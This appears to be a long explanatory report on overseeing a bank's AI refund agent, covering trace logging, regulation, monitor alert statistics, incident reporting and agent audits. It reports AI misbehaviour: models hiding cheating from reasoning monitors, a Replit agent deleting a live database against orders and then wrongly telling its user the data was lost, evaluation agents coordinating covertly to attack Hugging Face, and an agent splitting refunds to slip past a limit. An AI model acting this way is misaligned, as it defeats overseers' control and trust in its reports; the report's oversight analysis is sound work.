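When a customer complains that the refund agent refused her £60 in March, the bank needs the trace of that run, not a developer's test results, to answer her. It also needs traces when a monitor raises an alert, when the vendor updates the model, and when a regulator asks what went wrong. Nobody can know in advance which of the 50,000 monthly cases will matter, so the bank has to record all of them.

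### What a usable trace contains

| What the trace records | In the £60 case | What the bank can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | The model release and the instructions in use that day | Rerun the case, or check whether an update caused the refusal |
| Inputs | The customer's message, and her account as it stood when the agent read it | Distinguish a misread record from a wrong one |
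| Tool calls, in order | A search of March charges, but none of February's | Notice that the agent never looked at the duplicate charge |
| Credentials | The agent's own identity and its permission for this case | Distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's |
| Approvals and blocked actions | Who approved what, what the screen showed, and how long it took | Find out whether anyone really reviewed the case |
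| Results | The refusal sent to the customer, with no payment made | Distinguish an attempted action from a completed one |

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, similarly advises companies to record both what the agent requested and what happened, along with the model and policy versions active at the time. Versions are easy to overlook because the vendor often chooses them. Even a bank that records them can't rerun a case on a model the vendor has since withdrawn.

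An agent's tools should write the trace, because the agent's own account may be wrong, as it was in the headset test. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the company's personal agent keeps a full record of its actions, its plans and the permissions the user has approved, and the user can also ask it what it has done. A model composes that answer, so a reviewer should trust it less than a record from the software that carried out the action.

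Someone could also alter a trace afterwards. A common safeguard is to give each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If anyone edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party. The programme for AAIF's September 2026 conference included a related project, Agent Action Capsule, which uses an independent log to reveal later changes to an agent's records.

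### Which rules require records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they worked. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The provider of the bank's credit agent therefore has to decide what a sufficient log contains.

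Under Article 26, a deployer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that EU financial law already requires. These duties begin with the other high-risk rules in December 2027 and probably won't cover the refund agent. They also don't help much if the vendor hosts the agent and holds the logs, so the bank needs a contractual right to see the logs.

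Financial record-keeping rules matter more for refunds. The FCA requires firms to keep orderly records of their business, detailed enough for the regulator to check their compliance. Customers generally have six years from an event to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. If the bank deleted its traces after six months, it would no longer have them when many of these complaints arrived.

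American brokerage firms must keep specified records under FINRA's Rule 4511 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, often for three or six years. Neither rule mentions agents, but the law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that keeping only an agent's outputs won't satisfy them. It advises brokers to keep intermediate tool calls and data requests as regulatory records too, so that they can reconstruct the full chain of actions. This is a cautious reading of the rules, but a firm that follows it will also find its own mistakes more easily.

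### Keeping less personal data

A complete record of an agent's actions can conflict with data minimisation, the rule in data protection law that a company should hold only the personal data it needs. According to Mondaq's account of the DRCF's paper on agents, agents should both produce auditable records and access data only on a need-to-know basis.

Suppose the refund agent reads a year of transactions to find one duplicate charge. A trace that copies everything it read would create a second store of customers' spending data that thieves could target. The bank could instead copy only the two matching charges and store a reference to the dated version of the account, provided the account system keeps old versions. The trace should also identify the credential the agent used but leave out the secret key, so that people who can read the log can't use the key.

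Customers' messages are harder to reduce because people explain their debts, illnesses and divorces when they ask for money back. The bank could keep messages in a separate store that few employees can open. It might keep full traces for six months and a shorter record for six years. The shorter record would contain the decision, the relevant charges, the versions and any approvals. The bank could no longer rerun most cases after six months, so it should keep the full trace longer when a customer has complained, and perhaps for every refusal, since refused customers are the most likely to complain later.

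### What a log proves

If the agent splits a £350 refund, a good log proves that the agent's credential requested two payments of £175 a minute apart and that the payment system made both. It doesn't show why the agent split the refund. Similarly, an approval entry proves that someone clicked a button but doesn't prove that they checked the case.

A company can't use a log to prove that an agent did nothing beyond what was recorded unless every connection the agent has to outside systems is logged. This is fairly easy to arrange for an agent with five tools, but much harder for one that can write and run its own programs, because the log may show only that a program ran. For such an agent, the company also needs records from the network and from the systems the agent can reach.

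### Is written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not supply the missing explanation, because it can look complete and still omit what changed the answer. The refund agent, for example, might refuse rude customers more often but cite only the fee rules each time. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then selected the cases in which the hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

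Written reasoning can still be very useful for detecting misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. When they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention. A vendor that trains its agent to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could therefore make that reasoning less useful as evidence.

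In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If a deployer sees fewer alerts after moving to Astra, the agent may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more. Many developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave things out.

If the agent wrote "two payments will avoid the limit" in its reasoning before splitting the refund, that is good evidence of a workaround and justifies suspending the agent. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. The bank should keep whatever reasoning it can get, but base its answer to the customer on the refund policy and her account records. If those records show that the bank charged her twice, it owes her £60 whatever the agent wrote.

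### How many alerts are real?

The bank can't read the traces from all 50,000 runs each month, so software checks them and passes suspicious ones to staff. Suppose 50 of those runs break a rule, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Suppose 50 of 50,000 agent runs contain violations, and a monitor catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of good runs. It will catch 45 violations and wrongly flag about 500 good runs, so staff will receive about 545 alerts. About 8% of those alerts will be real, a share known as the monitor's precision. A vendor could accurately advertise the 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate even though staff would find nothing wrong in about 11 of every 12 alerts.

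| Situation | Violations caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | About 500 | 8% |
| The monitor catches 99% of violations | About 50 | About 500 | 9% |
| The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of good runs | 45 | About 50 | 47% |
| Only 5 runs break a rule | 4 or 5 | About 500 | Under 1% |

At ten minutes each, 545 alerts take about 91 hours to review, or more than half of one employee's month. Reducing false alarms would save most of that time, while catching more violations would barely affect it. The bank could have a second monitor check the alerts first. If that monitor kept 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 90% of the false ones, staff would get about 93 alerts, 43 of them real. The gain would be smaller if both monitors tended to make the same mistakes, as two versions of one model might.

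The total number of alerts is a poor guide to whether the agent is getting worse. If violations doubled to 100, alerts would rise only from 545 to about 589, which could easily be due to chance. Confirmed violations would double from 45 to 90, which is much easier to notice. The bank should report the number of confirmed violations to the executive responsible for the agent.

The bank also has to estimate what the monitor misses. A random sample would rarely include any of the five violations left in this example, so planting known violations in test traffic works better. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for violations like those is probably between 82% and 95%. Real violations may look different from planted ones, so the next test should also include any that customers or staff discover.

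British guidance sets out monitoring expectations in general terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA observed that firms using AI safely monitor live outcomes so that they can deal with problems quickly. The FCA also found firms that didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, The Paypers reports. Boards should receive regular information on outcomes. Mondaq reports that the FCA doesn't want firms to rely too heavily on people stepping in. If staff keep correcting the same error, the firm should consider changing the model or its use.

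### When a change calls for a new assessment

A change to the agent can make both its test results and its legal classification out of date. AAIF advises companies to review the classification whenever they change the model, instructions, tools, permissions or intended users.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | The main tests, including prompt injection, and the monitor's catch rate |
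| The agent gets a tool for closing accounts | Permissions, checkpoints, and whether its decisions now have significant effects on people |
| The limit rises from £200 to £300 | Expected losses and the daily ceiling |
| The agent starts reading customers' income | Its class under the AI Act and the data protection assessment |
| Staff stop confirming refunds to new accounts | Fraud tests, and whether another control replaces the confirmation |

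Muse, which Meta launched in Britain on 24 November 2026, is hard to cover with a single assessment because two people with the same version can have agents with quite different access and autonomy. Every purchase needs the user's approval, but for other tasks users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. A separate security agent checks Muse's actions, and the information it sends out, against what the user has allowed.

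Meta signed agreements with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's, easyJet and other companies that make it easier for its AI agent, Muse, to use their apps and websites. In the week before the launch, Reuters reported that Meta's own staff had found faults in Muse, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). One employee received a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In another case, Muse sent a message containing random bank account balances. Most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Meta says internal testing lets it add protections before release, but a company that integrates Muse would want to know which version had the bug and whether its own customers had used that version.

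British regulators are treating the UK launch of Meta's AI assistant, Muse, as the start of their assessment. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the authority now needs to examine how Muse works in practice, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, says in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta's voluntary reporting will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FCA will assess agentic services "including how they develop over time".

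Legal 500 identifies three kinds of update that can change the legal analysis even when a product's purpose stays the same: a new source of data, a new action or less human oversight. For example, a retailer might let an agent check the status of an order but want a separate review before it can request refunds. An agent that gains access to a user's inbox starts processing data about people who wrote to that user and have never heard of the service. An assistant that explains household spending might later start recommending loans, which can require authorisation.

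The bank can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few customers first. Suppose staff check the new version's first 500 decisions, which takes about 25 hours. They should find about five mistakes if the error rate is still 1%, and about 15 if it has risen to 3%. If the bank stops the release at ten or more mistakes, it will catch an update that triples the error rate about 93% of the time, and stop one that leaves the rate unchanged about 3% of the time. Rare failures may not show up in 500 cases, so the bank still needs the planted tests.

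All this depends on learning about the update. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms in the British survey of financial firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party AI systems. From 18 March 2027, the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) will also require banks and some other firms to notify the regulator of new or significantly changed arrangements with important suppliers, and to submit a register of them every year. A change is significant if it materially alters the nature, scale or complexity of the risks. Replacing the model behind a refund agent probably wouldn't qualify, but handing most of the bank's payments to the same vendor might.

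### What to report, and how fast

An agent's failure can trigger several reporting duties, each with its own definition and deadline.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider to the national authority | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 if someone died, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
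| GDPR, Article 33 (EU and UK versions) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major technology incident at a financial firm | Firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 after becoming aware |
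| FCA rules from 18 March 2027 | An operational incident that meets a threshold | Firm to the FCA | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that it meets the threshold |
| UK rules for payment service providers | A major operational or security incident | Provider to the FCA | 4 hours after first detecting it |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a credit agent against applicants could fall into the last category. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. This duty will matter in practice for credit agents once the high-risk rules apply.

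The FCA's new rules define an operational incident as one or more linked events that disrupt a firm's operations in a way that affects an outside user's service or data. TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules* sets out the three thresholds for reporting. A firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes the incident could cause consumers intolerable harm from which they can't easily recover, threaten the soundness of the firm or others in the market, or threaten the stability and integrity of the financial system. In *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), the FCA explains that it declined to set numerical thresholds because firms differ so much in size. A firm may set its own for internal use, but it can't leave a serious incident unreported just because it falls below them.

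This definition suits outages and data leaks better than bad decisions. If the refund agent emailed customers' statements to strangers, the bank would clearly have an incident affecting data, and would then consider how much harm the leak could do. If the agent wrongly refused refunds to 500 people in a month while every system ran normally, it is less clear that anything was "disrupted". The bank would still owe those customers their money, and it should probably tell its supervisor, because the FCA's Principle 11 already requires firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

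A bank needs to decide in advance who makes these judgements. It will have to update its report when circumstances change significantly and complete it within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if that is impracticable, according to PwC's *Regulators confirm operational incident and third-party reporting regime* (2026). Its operations chief doesn't need to sign off each report, so waiting for a signature is a poor reason to report late. PwC also notes that regulators want firms to prioritise fixing the incident over reporting it, and may be lenient if that causes a delay.

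### Near misses

In a near miss, an agent could have caused harm but was stopped or happened not to. Suppose a fraudster persuades the refund agent to send £900 to his account and the payment tool blocks the transfer. The FCA's March 2027 rules don't require a report, because they exclude near misses, including attacks that a firm has stopped. Firms should still consider reporting near misses to their supervisors through existing channels.

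In her October 2026 speech, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority and said that existing rules on major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The speech doesn't change the rules that firms must follow in March or define what would make a near miss significant.

That definition will be difficult to write. If the payment tool rejects 300 refunds a month for exceeding the limit, reporting each one would send the regulator hundreds of reports of an ordinary control working. But ignoring them all could hide one in which a fraudster had found a new way to direct the agent. A reasonable internal rule would be to record every blocked action, review them monthly by type, and investigate immediately if only one control prevented serious harm. The £900 attempt would qualify if the payment tool was the only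 remaining control that could stop the fraudster from getting the money.

### Two failures and how the companies responded

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He described in public posts how the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did restore it.

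The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it could do so much damage only because it had write access to the live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's experience also shows the risk of relying on an agent's account during an incident, since another customer might have believed the agent and given up on his data.

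In a much larger failure in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, which let them coordinate the attack. About 700 of them took part. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

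OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The ICO has since made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. Most of the deadlines in the table start when a company becomes aware of an incident or decides that it is serious, so a company that takes a week to notice can still report on time. The FCA has found that many firms reported incidents several days after detecting them. The 24-hour deadline should shorten that delay, but it does not make firms detect incidents sooner. A bank should therefore measure the time from an agent's first harmful action to when someone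 at the bank notices it, and test its detection by planting a violation without warning the staff who watch for alerts.

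## Independent audit and certification of agents

Almost everything the bank knows about its refund agent comes from its own staff, the vendor or the model developer, all of whom have reasons to want it used. In an independent audit, a party outside the team or company responsible for the agent examines it and states a conclusion. The bank can commission an audit, but more often its vendor will send a certificate and hope it answers the bank's questions.

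### Management systems, controls and behaviour

Auditors can examine quite different things. For the refund agent's £200 limit, an auditor of the vendor's management system checks that the vendor has a process for setting such limits and someone responsible for it. An auditor of controls checks that the payment tool enforces the limit and that nobody changed it without approval during the year. An auditor of behaviour gives the agent cases and watches whether it tries to get round the limit. A vendor could pass the first two audits even if its agent refused a third of valid claims.

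ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess their risks, put controls in place and evaluate the results (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, *AI Trust OS*, 2026). Certification bodies, rather than the International Organization for Standardization, certify organisations against the standard, and national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three accreditations for this work, from American, Dutch and British bodies. After the first audit, the certification body returns for shorter surveillance audits.

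The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm assesses a vendor's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Bandara and colleagues note that none of the criteria is specific to AI. A Type II report covers a stated period, often six to twelve months, so the auditor might check whether the vendor promptly removed the access of every programmer who left in that time. The report also lists the auditor's tests, any exceptions, and the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. A bank that doesn't read the report could miss that the vendor expects the bank to review the agent's permissions.

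AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to certify agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents certified under AIUC-1, counts 51 requirements in six areas: privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, an auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC also tests the agent, and its *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulations based on documented failures, including invented facts and prompt injection. Tecnoandroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI runs the tests and analyses the results, and that people make the final check.

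| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether a vendor's general controls worked over a stated period | An agent's safeguards, and its behaviour in tests |
| Who issues the result | An accredited certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC, using evidence from an auditor it has accredited |
| A problem it might find at the refund agent's vendor | Nobody assessed the risks of a new payment tool | A former programmer could still change the £200 limit | A hidden instruction made the agent pay a stranger |
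| A problem it could easily miss | The agent splits refunds | The agent splits refunds | The agent splits refunds only under the bank's own instructions |

A company can't use any of these documents to predict what the agent will do with the next customer. If the refund agent had passed all 5,000 AIUC simulations, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% by the calculation in the testing section, or about 30 of the bank's 50,000 monthly cases. That bound would hold only if the simulations were a random sample of the bank's cases, but AIUC builds them from past failures. They may be much harder than ordinary refunds and still omit the bank's most common problem.

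The certified agent may also differ from the one the bank uses. ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million voice agents, whose instructions and tools vary from customer to customer, and AIUC can hardly have tested them all. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. It advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and what testing supports the safety and society requirements, some of which a vendor can meet with documents alone.

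### Who stands behind an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which gives auditors who want repeat business some reason to be lenient.

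The assessment process adds another conflict. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, and its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes how AIUC looks for gaps in a vendor's safeguards and helps close them. AIUC then tests the result, before Schellman carries out the full audit. AIUC therefore tests safeguards that it helped to design, and it may be slow to notice a weakness in its own suggestion. Codes of ethics for accountants call this a self-review threat. Schellman avoids this threat by giving no advice.

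AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company. This is reasonable, but it depends on who pays the claims. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's of London. The more of the loss outside insurers cover, the less AIUC has at stake, apart from its reputation with them. Insurance also does little about harm that rarely leads to a claim. For example, a customer who wrongly loses £60 will probably complain to the bank or give up.

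In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, a more established body, announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing examinations. A bank would learn about the vendor's general controls and the agent's safeguards together. The AICPA's involvement may make the auditors' work more consistent, but AIUC still has an interest in the result.

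For now, an AIUC-1 certificate is useful evidence that someone outside the vendor tested the agent, and most vendors can't provide such evidence. The bank should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

### Why behaviour is hard to audit

Because an agent can handle the same case differently on each run, an auditor can't always confirm a failure by rerunning the case. If the refund agent splits the refund in 5% of runs of a case, an auditor who reruns that case 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing a split. She should report the number of failures and the number of runs, and use the original trace to show that the first failure occurred.

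The vendor may also change the model after the audit. Schellman (2026) describes quarterly tests under AIUC-1, which is frequent for a certification. But if the vendor replaces the model the day after a test, the agent could handle about 150,000 of the bank's cases before the next test. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results separately.

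How much an auditor can examine depends on who she works for. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's own teams can usually study the model and its training, outside auditors get partial access under agreed conditions, and independent researchers and users can often only send inputs and read the outputs. The bank's auditor could read every trace and permission at the bank but learn almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

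She then has to decide which failures matter. Agents have no equivalent of the materiality threshold used in financial audits, so two competent auditors could examine the same refund agent and reach opposite conclusions. In a financial audit, an error is material if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts, and auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit. The refund agent would be very unlikely to fail by that measure, because even £100,000 a month in mistaken refunds is trivial for a large bank, and a single leaked account record costs nothing until someone misuses it.

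Vadlamani and colleagues recall an earlier case of this with a simpler system, COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer, using a different measure, replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. An example with two invented customer groups shows how the same disagreement could arise over refunds.

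| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers the bank owes money | 800 | 400 |
| Refusals | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 120 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of customers with valid claims whom the agent refuses | 5% | 30% |

The vendor could truthfully report that refusals are equally reliable in both groups, even as a consumer organization truthfully reports that customers in group B with valid claims are six times as likely to lose their money. The bank has to choose which measure to use before the audit. For refunds, the second measure seems more important because it describes what happens to people the bank owes.

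Agents are harder to audit and certify when several act together. An AIUC-1 audit assesses a specific deployment, so two certified agents could still pass a disputed refund back and forth. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, and some failures will involve three or more agents. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC agreed that regulators should consider risks including interactions between agents and unexpected changes by providers. An auditor can partly address the problem by tracing whole cases from the customer's message to the payment, however many agents were involved.

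### What a sample of 60 can find

Auditors seldom check every use of a control. If it operates many times a day, they might examine 60 uses chosen at random. If they find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the control fails less than about 5% of the time. That is good enough for many office procedures, but a 5% failure rate would affect 2,500 of the refund agent's cases each month.

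Serious failures should be much rarer than that. If the agent sends money to the wrong person once in 1,000 cases, an auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen runs has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of finding at least one such failure, although the bank had around 50 misdirected payments that month.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of including at least one failure | Staff time at three minutes each |
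|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 26% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 150 hours |

An auditor can find more failures by searching where she expects them. A database query can list every customer who received two refunds on the same day, or every refund that went to a new account. If the 50 misdirected payments are all among 500 refunds to new accounts, a random sample of 60 from those 500 will almost certainly include several. She will find only the kinds of failure someone thought to search for this way, so she still needs a general random sample.

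Vadlamani and colleagues propose instead that the auditor keep estimating the risk that a deployed system is breaking a stated rule, and intervene when that risk becomes too high. The bank might set a limit of 1% for wrong refusals, have staff check a random sample every week, and suspend the agent if the evidence shows the rate has passed 1%.

Repeated checks need different statistics from a single audit. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the bank has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Statisticians have developed methods that control the error rate over the whole series, however often the bank checks, and Vadlamani and colleagues point to them as a basis for audits. These methods require more evidence before raising an alarm, so the bank would respond somewhat more slowly but have fewer needless shutdowns.

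### Who controls the auditor, and which model it uses

Checking thousands of runs by hand is expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI agents of their own. An outside firm with no financial interest in a company's refund agent might check it with an agent built on the same language model, and the two could make the same mistakes. Ordinary rules on independence don't cover this problem.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grading every audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, what the auditing system shares with the audited one, and how easily someone could have altered the evidence.

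| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
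| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, by inventing records before they enter a signed log with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component, and the auditor gets the data separately | Someone who breaks into the secure hardware that produced the records |

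The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the same model as the refund agent and relies on the agent's own account of its work, the audit gets a 0.

The case for the middle column starts from probability. Suppose the refund agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of a type of fault. If their errors are independent, only 1% of those faults get past both. If each agent misses a share *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5%, and at 1 the second agent catches nothing that the first missed.

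When both agents use the same model, their errors are likely to be highly correlated. A customer's message that tricks the refund agent into paying a stranger will probably also trick the auditing agent into approving the payment. Models also tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own output. Adding more auditing agents helps little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent reviewers. Even models from different vendors share many errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Kohli in which nine judge models from seven families were together worth about two independent votes.

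The paper then estimates how many of the faults missed by the audited agent an audit would report. The table shows four of the paper's arrangements, applied to a fault such as a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning.

| Arrangement | Faults found and reported |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% |
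| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident logs | 45.8% |
| Internal team, several vendors' models with fixed-rule checks, secure hardware | 51.6% |

On these figures, a bank would gain far more by changing the auditing model than by hiring an outside firm that uses the same one. But the figures come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs. To get 5.9%, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of the auditing agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's, and that an internal team reports 60% of what the auditing agent finds. Plausible changes to those two values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find themselves, so a competent internal team might do much better. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the percentages as detection rates for real systems.

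The result about evidence is sturdier. If an employee at the vendor can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, even an independent auditor can't detect the change from that log alone. Tamper-evident records would fix this, but they may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that applied the scheme to its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. The bank could have the same problem if a tamper-evident log kept only the first half of long customer messages. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state what each important record covers and omits.

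Taking the lowest of the three grades is crude because, by the paper's calculations, some arrangements that fail its suggested minimum for high-risk uses would find more faults than one that just passes. A reviewer should therefore ask for all three grades. The scheme is also new, and its only outside user so far is a company that graded itself.

A reviewer could still apply the scheme to a certificate in a few minutes. Under AIUC-1, the vendor pays for the audit, which limits the first grade to 2. If the bank can't find out which AI models AIUC uses to run and analyse its tests, the second grade can be no higher than 1, because undisclosed components don't count as independent. Ordinary provider logs would also get a 1. A vendor might object that the rule on undisclosed components punishes it for keeping trade secrets, but the bank could accept a confidential answer.

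### AI agents as auditors

An independent AI auditor may still do the job badly. Muth and Margraf (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, using IT-Grundschutz, the information security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. To obtain a security certificate with this method, a company has to document its systems and check them against thousands of requirements. The office publishes a complete worked example for an invented manufacturer, RecPlast, and the researchers used its expert answers as the answer key.

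They built five agents for different parts of the work, such as listing the company's systems, working out which depend on one another, and deciding whether the company meets each requirement. They compared five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each step started from the correct results of the previous step, so early errors couldn't carry over and lower later scores, as they would in a real audit.

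The agents were moderately useful for gathering information. Claude 4.5 Haiku found the most components, 75 of 134, and listed 188 in all. The extra ones appeared in RecPlast's documents, and an auditor the researchers interviewed welcomed them because people often overlook small connected devices. The same model found 70% of the 881 dependencies between systems, but more than half of those it proposed were wrong. Models often proposed a plausible connection, such as one between a web server and a certain type of database, without evidence that RecPlast had one.

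The final check went much worse. For each of 3,497 requirements, an agent had to decide whether the company met it fully, partly or not at all, or didn't need to meet it. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right 32% of the time. RecPlast fully met 2,854 requirements, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. Such a program would be useless as an auditor, but the comparison shows how far the agents were from the experts. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered "no" 2,143 times, though "no" was the right answer for only 97 requirements. The agents could find a passage about a security measure but couldn't tell whether it proved that the company had put the measure in place.

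The models were small or are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but RecPlast's tidy documents are easier to work with than most companies' records. The study tested audits of computer security rather than of agents' behaviour. In audits of behaviour, the auditing system reads traces, and the question is often simpler. Muth and Margraf conclude that agents should prepare evidence for human auditors and leave the judgment to them, which fits the results. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly want every audit opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to refuse.

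Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents that help accounting firms with audits, announced in May that its agents had achieved AIUC-1 certification. Oversight of automated audit tools has been weak in Britain, where a review by the Financial Reporting Council, the audit regulator, found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how the tools affected the quality of their audits (cited in Ghanem and Al-Bander).

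### Checking every case

An AI auditor is attractive mainly because it can examine all of the refund agent's 50,000 monthly cases. When failures are rare, this can be better than checking a small sample perfectly, even if the auditor misses most of them. Suppose 50 of the cases involve a serious failure. A random sample of 60 cases would contain an average of 0.06 of these failures. If an auditing agent on the same model as the refund agent caught only 10%, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions imply, it would find about five. One from a different vendor might find about 25.

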